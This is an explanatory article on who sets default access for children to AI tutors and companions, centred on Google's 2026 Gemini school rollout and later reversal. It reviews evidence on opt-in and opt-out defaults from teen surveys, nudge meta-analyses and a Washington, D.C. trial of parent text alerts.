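# Opt-in and opt-out defaults for children's access to AI companions and tutors

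## Defaults, and who sets them for a child

A default is what happens if nobody acts. Children's access to conversational AI (software such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini that answers questions in ordinary language) depends in part on defaults. A child may have the service until someone objects, or go without it until someone agrees. Schools, technology companies, parents and legislatures all set such defaults, both for chatbots that help with schoolwork and for those that children talk to for company. No known trial has randomised the default for a child's own access to a chatbot, so much of the evidence on its effects comes from other settings, such as pensions and organ donation, or from studies of children who already use chatbots.

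A 12-year-old whose school uses Google Classroom, a website where teachers post assignments and pupils hand them in, could open it in mid-August 2026 and find a new Gemini tab that offered to turn class materials into flashcards and practice quizzes. In a bulletin of 4 August, Google (2026) had told administrators, the school or district employees who control which services pupil accounts can use, that the tab would be on by default for students of all ages from 10 August. It would appear only where administrators already allowed students to use Gemini products and had not turned the tab off. Parents did not have to agree. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a high-school principal in Ohio learned of the change from a news story, although Google had announced the plan on its blog in June. On 1 December eight parents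 sued, alleging that Google had activated Gemini without notifying families. According to *Berkeley Parent Joins Fight to Keep Google's AI Out of Public School* (Maxwell, 2026), they want a judge to make Google remove Gemini from its education products or let parents decide. By then Google had said that it would turn its AI tools off for school pupils unless administrators turned them on, a change planned for 2027 according to *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026).

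### Opt-in, opt-out, active choice and ban

The Gemini tab followed an opt-out rule, under which access is on until an authorised person turns it off. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot follows an opt-in rule in schools, so an authorised person must turn it on first. Jiang reports that it is off by default in pupils' accounts and that a district's administrator can turn it on for students aged 13 and over.

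Active choice means asking for an explicit yes or no, with neither preselected. For example, a school might send parents a form with two empty boxes. Some parents will never return it, so a district that adopts active choice must still decide whether their children get access by default.

When a vendor or school district bans access, no one later in the chain of decisions can allow it. Robb, co-author of a large American survey on AI companions, recounts that Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 after lawsuits alleging links to teenage suicides. Chicago Public Schools is among the districts that block generative AI, according to CBS News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools*. Copilot is opt-in from age 13 and banned for younger children.

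These labels mean little unless we know whose choice they describe. The Gemini tab was opt-out for the administrator, but parents whose children had school accounts had no choice, which is their complaint in the December lawsuit. Parents also have no choice when an administrator leaves Copilot off, which is in effect a ban for those who would have said yes.

### Access, protections and data

A default can determine whether a child can use a service, which protections apply (such as content filters, time limits or alerts to a parent), and what the company may do with the child's data.

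If parents do nothing, access that is on by default lets a child use a product, while a protection that is on by default restricts what the child can do. Love146, a charity that works against child exploitation, compares two product decisions from 2026. Apple previewed software that, without any setup by a parent, blurs nude images in messages for everyone under 18 and requires a parent's approval before a child under 13 opens an unfamiliar website. Meta turned on Instants, a feature for sending disappearing photos, in existing teenage Instagram accounts, and a teenager or parent who objected had to find the setting. Love146 approves of Apple's default and condemns Meta's, which is consistent because it judges both by where inaction leaves the child. Apple's rule for websites also combines the two kinds of default, since a protection that is on by default makes access to every new site opt-in.

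Most of the controls parents have over chatbots concern access. Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, describe the existing tools as coarse. These tools determine whether, when and where a child can use AI, but a child who is allowed access gets the same chatbot as everyone else. The researchers showed 24 parents 12 simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot and asked what they would want to change. Most wanted an alert when a child raised a sensitive topic, and many of their other requests concerned the wording of individual answers. A sample of 24 cannot show how many parents would use such controls, but it does suggest that access controls alone would not give these parents what they wanted. Companies have begun to respond. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has announced age-appropriate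 behaviour by default for teenage users.

Torney writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that administrators, too, cannot stop pupils from talking to Gemini about personal or mental-health matters once it is on. Torney heads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, whose tests in January 2026 found that the school version of Gemini treated a sixth-grader (aged 11 or 12) and a high-school senior the same. Because administrators have no setting that allows study help but blocks personal conversations, the access default also determines whether pupils are protected from those conversations.

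Data defaults can differ from both. When Google opened Gemini to pupils aged 13 and over on American school accounts in 2024, it promised not to train the model on their chats, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024). Two years later, Torney reports, Google was introducing a separate personalisation setting that uses saved activity and location data, covers the school accounts of under-18s, and stays on unless someone opts out. Whose consent counts is also disputed. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025) reports that Google, in a lawsuit over data collection on school laptops, argued that it didn't need parents' permission because it had the schools'. If courts accept the argument, the school will decide for the family on data as well as on access.

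### The chain of deciders

At least six parties can affect whether a child uses a particular chatbot. A legislature can forbid a product, require consent, or oblige others to decide. Since the summer of 2026, for example, Ohio has required every school district to have an AI policy. The vendor decides whom to admit and which settings to offer. Anthropic bars minors from its chatbot Claude, while OpenAI runs the teenage version of ChatGPT on personal accounts, outside the districts' account systems. If a vendor offers a setting for schools, the administrator applies it to whole groups at once. Google explains in its bulletin how to put users under 18 in a separate unit and turn the tab off only for that unit.

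Teachers decide whether a class uses the chatbot for a particular piece of work. Parents control the devices at home and, through tools such as Google's Family Link, a child's personal access to Gemini. The child decides whether to open the chatbot. Children also get round rules. Driscoll and colleagues cite earlier research in which children regularly bypassed comparable phone restrictions.

A party lower in this chain can often restrict what a party above it has allowed, but can seldom expand it. Its restrictions also work only on the routes it controls. Maxwell reports that a parent in Berkeley, California, said the school district had assured families that pupils could not reach the Gemini website, yet AI-generated answers still appeared in Google's search results. The Ohio principal in Jiang's article said that nearly all the school's students already had the chatbot on their smartphones.

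The chain also separates the person who decides from the person who lives with the result. In the standard examples of default-setting, these are nearly the same person. An employer may enrol a worker in a pension plan, but the worker pays the contributions, draws the pension and can leave. The law may presume that adults are willing to donate their organs, but they can register a refusal. With a chatbot in a school account, the vendor picks the default and the administrator can override it, but the pupil is the one who learns or fails to learn, and who bears any harm. *Lawsuit Blames a School-Issued Chromebook for Student’s Mental Health Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes an allegation, so far unproven, that a 13-year-old used a school laptop and Gemini to get problematic responses about her mental health. A cautious administrator can also leave a pupil worse off if the chatbot would have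 given help that the pupil cannot get elsewhere.

This separation limits what one can infer when a default is left in place. If most workers stay in a pension plan, one might cautiously argue that the plan suits them. But a chatbot that most districts leave on is evidence of what administrators do, and almost no evidence of what pupils or parents want.

It also slows the correction of mistakes, because children often keep bad experiences to themselves. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 17% of the 9-to-17-year-olds who had used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those had told a trusted adult. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that 63% of people aged 12 to 21 who had sought mental-health advice from chatbots had told nobody. Parents often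 don't know that their children use chatbots. In the Pew Research Center survey *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots, while only about half of parents said their teenager did.

### Tutors, companions and general-purpose chatbots

An AI tutor is a conversational AI that a school or company offers to help a pupil learn school material. An AI companion is one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini can be either, depending on what the child types. Driscoll and colleagues point out that these products combine information search, creative writing and emotional support in a single conversational interface.

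In OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, describes using chatbots to generate practice test questions. Sharda also kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" when frightened of failing a chemistry test.

The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, and the research organisation Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Twelve per cent had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of those had used tools not designed for the purpose. Sixty-five per cent said they had no one they trusted to confide in. A district that turns on a general-purpose chatbot as a tutor is therefore also setting the default for a possible companion, unless the vendor has restricted the topics it will discuss.

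### How many children use chatbots

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, and so have about half of children aged 9 to 12. Besides the Pew survey and the Common Sense Media census, two other surveys cover young people's use of AI. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of middle- and high-school students, and OPB reports the results. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports an earlier survey, from 2025, only about companions.

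| Survey | Dates | Sample | Ever used | For schoolwork | For company or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17 | 64% (chatbots) | 54% | 16% casual conversation; 12% emotional support or advice |
| Common Sense Media census | 18–26 March 2026 | 1,204 US children aged 9–17 | 67% (chatbots) | 85% of AI users | 37% of AI users, to discuss feelings or personal problems |
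| The Jed Foundation | October 2025 to April 2026 | Over 5,500 students in 21 US schools and districts | 90% (chatbots) | Nearly two-thirds for schoolwork and also for company or in distress | See previous column |
| Common Sense Media companion survey | 2025 | US teenagers aged 13–17, nationally representative | 72% (companions) | Outside its scope | About a third, for social interaction and relationships |

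The 90% figure is the least safe to generalise because the students came from schools and districts that had enrolled with the foundation. The census percentages for schoolwork and feelings are not directly comparable with Pew's because they are shares of children who use any AI, including the summaries above search results. Since 86% of the sample used AI in some form, the percentages are equivalent to roughly 73% and 32% of all children aged 9 to 17.

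Estimates of companionship vary most, probably largely because the questions differ. The companion survey described companions as something teenagers could use to chat about their day, talk through feelings or role-play with fictional characters, and it excluded homework helpers, according to the wording in Robb's presentation. On that broad description, 72% had tried one. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives 52% for use at least a few times a month and 13% for daily use. The narrower figure of about a third, for social interaction and relationships, is close to the census's 32%, but Pew's 12% for emotional support is much lower. A reasonable estimate for the share of minors who have used a chatbot for personal support is about an eighth to a third, and it may be rising. HealthDay reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought mental-health advice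 from chatbots, up from 13.1% in a survey a year earlier, though both figures may include young adults.

Children begin using chatbots before 13, the minimum age for most popular ones. The census found that 58% of 9-to-12-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with 71% at ages 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17; OPB, also drawing on Common Sense Media's data, reports nearly half for the youngest group. When asked which AI they used most often, 40% of all the children in the census named ChatGPT and 24% named a Google product. An administrator can block the ChatGPT website on a school laptop but has no control over a pupil's own phone, where the default depends on the vendor and the parents.

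## Who controls access in a school, and the case of Google Gemini

Between spring 2025 and November 2026, Google introduced or announced four defaults for children's access to Gemini. For under-13s at home, access was on by default and later off by default. For pupils at school, the defaults are the opt-out rule of August 2026 and the opt-in rule that Google plans to replace it with. Identifying who controlled access in each case requires knowing whose inaction determined whether a child had access and what else the same setting controlled.

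### Under-13s at home

In spring 2025 Google emailed parents who used Family Link to supervise a child's account, telling them that children under 13 would soon be able to use Gemini. The email, as summarised in Li's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link*, suggested homework help and storytelling as uses, asked parents to remind children that Gemini isn't human, and explained where to disable it. A child could start using Gemini without asking anyone. According to The Record's *New Google program targeting children with AI chatbot may violate FTC privacy*, Google would notify parents once the child had opened the chatbot, and they could turn it off then. This was an opt-out rule, and a parent who missed the email would not be notified again until the child had started.

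Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, told the Federal Trade Commission that the arrangement appeared to be illegal. They based their argument, in *Potential COPPA Violations in Google's Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025), on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Its rules require a company to get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and to get consent again for any material change in what it collects or how it uses the information. Parents had agreed to a supervised account. The groups argued that adding a chatbot was a material change, so the earlier agreement did not cover it. Google declined to comment to The Record.

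Google later reversed the default. According to its current help page, a parent must enable access before a child under 13 can use Gemini with a supervised account. The change came between 30 June 2025, when RNZ's *Google rolls out its Gemini chatbot to Kiwi kids* (2025) described the rollout as automatic, and 25 May 2026, the date of a stored copy of the help page with the new wording. EPIC and Fairplay had argued for asking parents first, but the timing alone cannot show that their complaint led to the change. Google does not offer Gemini on supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

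The parent's switch for Gemini does not control all of a child's access to Google's AI. Nelson (2026), in *Is Google Gemini Safe for Kids?*, describes setting up an account for an imaginary 10-year-old. Getting the permission to work took over an hour, and Nelson found that a child without permission could log out and use Gemini in a web browser. Nelson writes for BrightCanary, which sells an app for monitoring children, and one test cannot show how many children do this, but any parent can check it in a minute. According to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*, Family Link has separate controls for Gemini and Search, and AI answers stay on in Search.

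### From the 2025 plan to the August 2026 default

Teenagers could use Gemini on personal accounts from November 2023, but THE Journal reported that Google held back the version for school accounts until June 2024 to gather feedback and build more controls. Administrators could then turn it on or off.

A year later, Google promised in *5 new ways we're helping students and young people learn and grow* to extend Gemini to younger pupils' school accounts, with administrators still in control. According to LHRIC's *Google Workspace for K-12*, a page from a technology service for school districts in New York State, administrators had to opt out by 1 August 2025 if they did not want the Gemini app or Google's research tool NotebookLM turned on at the top level of their accounts. This appears to be the plan that Torney says was announced for the start of that school year but not carried out.

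The default that did take effect was for the Gemini tab in Google Classroom, which only teachers and students aged 18 and over could use until August 2026. This default relied on earlier permission. Under Google's bulletin, a younger pupil would get the tab if the district had the "Gemini in Classroom" control on and had also turned on the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook for that pupil.

Administrators had six days after the bulletin before the tab arrived, or about two months if they had seen Google's blog post in June. According to Jiang, Google says that the June post gave schools time to prepare, that administrators can turn Gemini off at any time, and that the tab keeps pupils' work with the chatbot grounded in their course materials. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected that schools normally take time to evaluate a new tool before pupils have it, but this time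 had to decide almost at once. According to Torney, several administrators told the New York Times that they learned of the change only after it had happened.

Google is right that administrators could refuse the change. But Google cannot infer what an administrator wanted from their silence if they had not heard of it. No one appears to have counted how many administrators were unaware, so the evidence supports the complaint but does not show how common the problem was.

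### Inherited consent

Google could describe the August change as limited to schools that had already agreed, but those schools had agreed to something else. Inherited consent occurs when a vendor extends an earlier agreement to a new feature or a new group of users.

Suppose that in 2025 a district left Gemini in Classroom on because it helped teachers plan lessons, and also turned on the Gemini app for some of its pupils. In August 2026 those two settings together gave the same pupils a chatbot inside the website where they collect their homework, without anyone in the district making a further change.

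Consent can also pass down through the account structure. Administrators of Google accounts sort users into a tree of organisational units, perhaps with the whole district at the top and a unit below it for each school or age group. According to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, a unit whose status is "Inherited" follows the unit above it, while an "Overridden" unit keeps its own setting even if the one above changes. If an administrator turns a service on at the top so that the high school can try it, an elementary-school unit gets it too, unless someone has explicitly turned it off for that unit. The 2025 instructions worked in the same way, since units in which someone had already turned Gemini off would have stayed off.

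According to Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, a group's setting overrides a unit's setting. A pupil in a unit where the tab is off could therefore still have it through a group, such as a coding club, if someone turned it on for that group.

It is hard to avoid letting some new features inherit an administrator's earlier approval. If vendors had to ask again about every new button, administrators would probably stop reading the requests. When Google added practice tests for JEE Main, an Indian engineering entrance exam, everyone with access to the Gemini app got them automatically, whatever their age. That changed little for pupils, who could already ask Gemini for practice questions. Opening an adult tool to children is a much bigger change, because an administrator who approved it for 18-year-olds has not considered whether it suits a child of eight. COPPA's test of material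 change, written for parents' consent to data practices, would work here too. Minor additions could inherit the earlier approval, but a new age group or a new kind of use should require a new one.

### New York and Los Angeles take the decision back

On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced that they were overriding vendors' defaults. New York City is barring pupils through eighth grade (about age 14) from all pupil-facing software with generative AI for one year, according to *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (Associated Press, 2026). Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but companion chatbots are off limits in every grade. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for all of its estimated 378,000 pupils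 while it develops a policy, a decision that surprised some district officials.

Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York had blocked it the next month. But by August 2023 New York's schools chancellor had embraced the chatbot and the Los Angeles superintendent was looking into a looser policy. In March 2026 New York proposed guidelines that would have let individual teachers decide on most pupil use, then shelved them after a backlash. In under four years, the power to decide had moved from the district towards the teacher and back. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if the districts loosen their rules again, because parents and teachers in both cities now campaign for restrictions.

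It is also easier to announce a ban than to find every AI feature it covers. New York officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs already used in the city's schools but did not name the programs, according to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC’s new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026). They have also admitted having little hard data on how much AI the schools use. Turning off Gemini alone would have left the AI features on in most of those programs.

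New York's plan to adopt AI in its high schools is deliberate, and differs from an inherited adoption at almost every step, because the city has decided which pupils may use which products and who will supervise them. It will let some pupils use a handful of AI platforms in pilot programmes supervised by educators, and will give all high-school pupils classes on AI twice a year. Smaller districts have also put preparation before access. Plymouth High School in Ohio kept Gemini off because its teachers had not been trained, Jiang reports, while Cumberland County in North Carolina trained principals, counsellors and teachers over the summer.

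A deliberate decision to allow access can still be a poor one. The coalition that campaigned for New York's moratorium objects to the pilots and to the lack of measures for judging the tools. Without such measures, the city may know at the end of the year that pupils used the platforms but not whether they learned anything from them.

### Google's November announcement

In October Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Google asking why it had made AI features the default on school devices. On 3 November the company changed its policy so that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will be off for K-12 accounts (kindergarten through high school) until an administrator turns them on. The change will begin in the United States and then extend worldwide, according to Kitson (2026), in *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default*.

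Google told the news agency AFP that it had not set a date. If the 2027 timetable McNeal reported is right, the August default still applied to school accounts in early December 2026. If Google turns the services off everywhere, including in districts that now have them on, all earlier approvals will lapse, including consent inherited in August, and administrators will have to decide again.

### Bundling

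Under the announced terms, schools will not be able to offer Google Search without its AI features, so a school that refuses the AI also loses Search. Requiring customers to take both services or neither is called bundling.

Chris Phillips, Google's vice-president for education, gave the technical reason that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". The company also said that schools had asked for control and that the change gave them "more choice, not less". Google prefers to address worries about cheating by offering a different kind of AI rather than removing AI. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) presents Guided Learning, a mode that is supposed to encourage critical thinking, as an addition to Classroom and Search. A trial in Search at American schools was due later in November, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls*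 (2026). Torney's team had found in January that pupils could easily switch out of the same mode in Gemini.

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using a monopoly to force AI into public schools. *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access* (Mills, 2026) reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar charge.

Part of the bundle was already in place before the announcement. The Next Web's earlier article, *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”*, reported the complaint that schools could not disable the AI in Search without blocking Google altogether. New York's school district had slightly more control. It told AFP that it had disabled the Gemini chatbot and AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, on pupils' Chromebooks. It had to ask Google to disable AI Overviews, the summaries above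 ordinary search results.

Whether schools now gain or lose choice depends on how many of its AI tools Google ties to Search, and the accounts differ. Kitson's article describes a link between Search and the AI features inside it, which would let a school turn on Search and leave the Gemini chatbot off. Mills describes a choice between accepting the full set of AI tools and having no Search at all. Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, refers to an "on/off" switch for AI, which could fit either account.

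| What a school could give its pupils | Before the change | After, if Google ties Search only to its own AI features | After, if Google ties Search to all its AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without any AI | No | No | No |
| Search with AI, but no Gemini chatbot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search with AI and the Gemini chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither Search nor Gemini | Yes | Yes (the default) | Yes (the default) |

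Under the narrower arrangement, schools keep the options they had and only the default changes. Administrators who want the service have to act to get it, which is a real gain for those who don't want it, but schools have no more choice than before. Under the wider arrangement, schools lose the option in the second row, which is roughly New York's current position. Neither arrangement gives schools the option in the first row, which is what New York asked for.

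The technical reason may explain why Search now has no switch for turning off AI, but it does not show that Google could not build one. New York's success in disabling AI Mode suggests that at least some of the AI features can be turned off separately. Only Google knows what a separate version for schools would cost.

Bundling also makes it harder to tell from opt-ins whether districts want AI. A district that would prefer Search without AI, but can't do without Search, will accept the bundle, and so will a district that is eager for AI. If nearly every district opts in during 2027, Google will be able to report high adoption, but the figure will mostly measure how much schools need a search engine.

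### Questions to ask of a vendor's setting

An administrator can put the same questions to any vendor, preferably in writing and before the school year starts.

1. Who last set this, and for which pupils? In Google's console, an "Inherited" status means that nobody has made a separate decision for that unit. If the answer for younger pupils should be no, the administrator should set it to off explicitly.

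2. Will the district's yes extend to new features or younger pupils? A vendor may refuse to promise that it will ask again. The district can then approve a service for one school year only and review it each summer.

3. What else goes off with it? The link between Search and AI is not the only one of its kind. According to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*, an administrator who wants to control the saving of pupils' Google Search history does so by turning off the whole Search and Assistant service.

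4. How else could a pupil reach the same chatbot? In some paid education editions, Gemini is on by default in Gmail, Docs and other programs, and Google warns that turning it off in one leaves a way in through another. With Gemini off in Drive and Docs, for example, a user can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet. A web browser in which the pupil has not signed in may be another route.

5. What happens to the current setting when the vendor changes its default? Google's August bulletin answered this for schools that had the tab off. For 2027, districts that now have Gemini on should ask whether it will go off, and on what date, so that a class does not lose a tool halfway through a project.

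6. Who receives the notice, and how long before the change? A post on a company blog reaches whoever reads the blog. A district can ask for an email to a named employee, and can make that employee responsible for telling principals and parents.

7. Does a pupil's account do what the settings imply? Google's changes can take up to 24 hours to apply. After that, the administrator can sign in with a test account from each age group and try to open the chatbot, on a phone as well as on a school laptop.

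## How many families enrol under each default

A district that controls its own settings can still leave the decision about AI to parents, but the default largely determines how many children are enrolled. In 2015, schools in Washington, D.C., offered parents a free service that texted them about their children's absences, missing work and low grades. Fewer than 1% of parents joined when they had to use a website, 11% joined when they could reply to a text, and 95% stayed in when the schools enrolled them automatically. How far these figures apply to chatbots depends partly on why so few parents change a default.

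### Why parents stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three mechanisms, called ease, endorsement and endowment. To see how they differ, suppose a school texts parents that their child will have an AI tutor from Monday unless they reply STOP.

One explanation for the gap in enrolment between the two defaults is ease, since keeping the default takes no effort. Under an opt-out default, a parent who reads the school's text at work, means to think about it and then forgets has accepted the tutor. If the school had asked for a reply of START to enrol, the same parent would have turned it down. If this explanation is right, opt-in enrolment should fall with every extra step, and busy or indifferent parents should make up most of the gap. Parents with strong views will reply under either default unless replying is hard.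 Chile, for example, made refusing organ donation harder when it replaced a tick box with a notarised statement.

Endorsement means that people take the default as advice. A parent may assume that a school that gives every pupil a tutor thinks the tutor is good, and may take an opt-in offer to mean that the tutor is an optional extra. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. An opt-out default that parents attribute to a teacher they trust should therefore enrol more children than one they attribute to Google.

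The endowment effect is people's tendency to judge a change against what they already have, and to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Once children have used the tutor for a term, parents who opt out are taking something away from them. Before the launch, children have no tutor to lose, and many parents will still think of school without a chatbot as normal. More parents will probably opt out at the launch than a year later.

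To test the three mechanisms, two trained coders rated how strongly each of the pooled studies was likely to have triggered them. Effects were larger in studies that scored higher on endorsement or endowment, but not in those that scored higher on ease. But the ratings were educated guesses, and few of the studies had varied the effort of switching, so this is weak evidence that ease doesn't matter. When the Washington schools made signing up easier, enrolment rose from 0.8% to 11.3%.

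### What the pooled studies show

A default is one kind of nudge, a change to the context of a choice that leaves every option open. The evidence behind the claim that nudges don't work mostly concerns other kinds, so the claim may not apply to defaults.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of many kinds of nudge. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data to allow for unpublished studies that found no effect. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with trials run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States.

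Most of these researchers measure effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For a yes-or-no choice, Jachimowicz and colleagues used a version that can be written as *d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂, where *p*₁ is the share who end up with the option under opt-out and *p*₂ the share under opt-in. With their average effect of 0.68, switching from opt-in to opt-out would raise enrolment from 10% to about 38%, or from a third to about two thirds.

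| Analysis | What it covers | Average effect | Bearing on defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in; 73,675 people | *d* = 0.68; 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices | Direct |
| Mertens and colleagues | Over 450 effects from many kinds of nudge | *d* = 0.43 for all nudges (0.45 before a correction); 0.62 for defaults in the first version | Direct for the second figure only |
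| Maier and colleagues | The same data, adjusted for publication bias | *d* = 0.04 for all nudges; 0.12 for the group that includes defaults | Indirect |
| DellaVigna and Linos | 126 government trials; 23 million people | 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 in journals | None, because the sample leaves out changes of default |

The effect of defaults varied widely around the average. Opt-out clearly increased the share of people who ended up with the option in 46 of the 58 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and reduced the share in two. Almost none of this variation was sampling error. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices, but most of the variation remained unexplained, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect at any one school.

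Maier and colleagues found that the average effect of nudges in general almost disappeared after correction for publication bias. They did not estimate defaults separately, but grouped them under "structure" with changes to the range of options and to the consequences of choosing them. The corrected estimate for that group was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the evidence for an average effect was inconclusive. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if the group had some average effect as if it had none.

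Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) criticised the original pooling in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. They put the corrected average for all nudges between −0.01 and 0.08, but named defaults as one of the few techniques that might be expected to have large and consistent effects. They relied on Jachimowicz and colleagues, whose check for publication bias suggested that the missing studies had larger effects. Adding eight such studies would have raised their average to 0.80, but Jachimowicz and colleagues urged caution about the bias tests because the results varied so much.

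Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that many nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. In the critics' own models, effects in the intended direction averaged 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These averages had to be positive because they leave out every negative effect, so they don't show that nudging works overall. But the objection does give officials a reason to look up the evidence on the particular technique.

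DellaVigna and Linos provide the best evidence on how nudges perform when governments use them. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals and 1.4 points in government trials. They attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A district that plans to send parents a better-worded reminder about an opt-in form should expect a gain nearer to 1.4 points than to 8.7. Neither figure can be used to estimate the effect of changing the default.

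### The trial in Washington

The Washington trial is more useful to a school than any of these averages, because it compared defaults for a school technology and tracked the pupils' grades. Bergman, Lasky-Fink and Rogers, in *Simplification and defaults affect adoption and impact of technology*, randomly assigned all 6,976 pupils in 12 middle and high schools to four groups. The schools were relatively low-performing, and 81% of their pupils were Black. From January to June 2015, the service could text an enrolled parent up to three times a week: on Tuesday about missed classes, on Thursday about missing assignments and on Saturday about any course in which the child's average was below 70%.

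Parents of the 2,673 pupils in the control group could sign up on a website, but the researchers did not tell them about the service. The other parents received one of three messages. The first told them to turn the service on through the website and to phone the school for their account details. The second let them turn it on by replying START. The third described the service and said parents could change it on the website or by replying STOP.

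| | Opt-in by website | Opt-in by reply | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 773 | 825 | 2,705 |
| Parents with a working mobile number | 526 | 558 | 1,790 |
| Parents who enrolled or stayed enrolled | 4 (0.8%) | 63 (11.3%) | 1,697 (94.8%) |
| Change in grade point average, compared with control | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| Change in courses failed per pupil, compared with control | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.23 |
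| Earlier grade point average of enrolled parents' children | 2.41 | 2.14 | 1.89 |
| Enrolled parents who had used the website before | 100% | 39.7% | 31.3% |

The enrolment percentages exclude the third of families for whom the school had no working mobile number. The changes in grades and failed courses include those families because they are intention-to-treat effects, which are averages over everyone in a group, whether or not the service reached them.

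Only the opt-out group's grades improved reliably. The gain was small, at 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with a control group average of 1.89. Pupils in the control group failed an average of 2.4 courses over the two terms, and opt-out reduced that by about a tenth, or roughly one fewer failed course for every four pupils. Bergman and colleagues estimate that this is half the reduction that intensive tutoring achieves, for less than 1% of the cost. Some schools were already sending absence texts, mostly to parents in the opt-out group, but the result held when the researchers allowed for this.

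The texts may have helped the families who opted in even though the opt-in groups showed no clear improvement, because the average effect on a group is roughly the share enrolled multiplied by the effect on those who enrol. About 63% of all families in the opt-out group were enrolled and had a working number, so a gain of 0.06 for the group implies about 0.1 for each enrolled pupil. If the 8% of families who enrolled by replying START gained as much, their group's average would rise by less than 0.01. Bergman and colleagues calculate that a school using that method would need more than 30,000 pupils to detect any effect on grades.

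The same arithmetic would apply to a school that tries out an AI tutor by inviting parents to opt in and then compares its average grades with last year's. It will probably see no change, whether the tutor is good or useless. Harm from a chatbot that only a few children used would not show up in the average either. To detect either effect, the school would have to follow the enrolled pupils and compare them with similar pupils who had no access.

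### Which families enrolled

Parents who opted in tended to have children with better grades. Bergman and colleagues warn that opt-in could therefore widen the gap between stronger and weaker pupils. This is plausible, but the trial's evidence for it is weak. The figure of 2.41 comes from the children of only four families, and the differences among the three groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13, so gaps at least this large would turn up about 13% of the time if the groups had the same average).

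The difference in earlier use of the website looks more reliable (p = 0.006), but it also depends heavily on those four parents. All four had used the website before, which is unsurprising because they had to sign up through it. Among parents who enrolled by text, 25 out of 63 had used it before, and a difference of a few parents would have made that share equal to the opt-out group's.

Opt-out enrolled families much like the rest of the school. Their children's earlier grade average was 1.89, close to the 1.92 for everyone assigned to the opt-out group. This mattered because pupils with below-average grades gained most. They failed about a third of a course fewer, on average, when the school enrolled their parents automatically.

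Staying enrolled is weak evidence that a parent wants a service. After the school year ended, the researchers asked parents to reply YES if they would be interested in something similar the next year. Of the parents in the opt-out group who received the messages as planned, 15.5% said yes, compared with 16.4% in the group that could reply START and 11.3% in the website group. So about 95% of parents kept the service when they were enrolled by default, but fewer than one in six expressed interest in a similar one when that required a reply.

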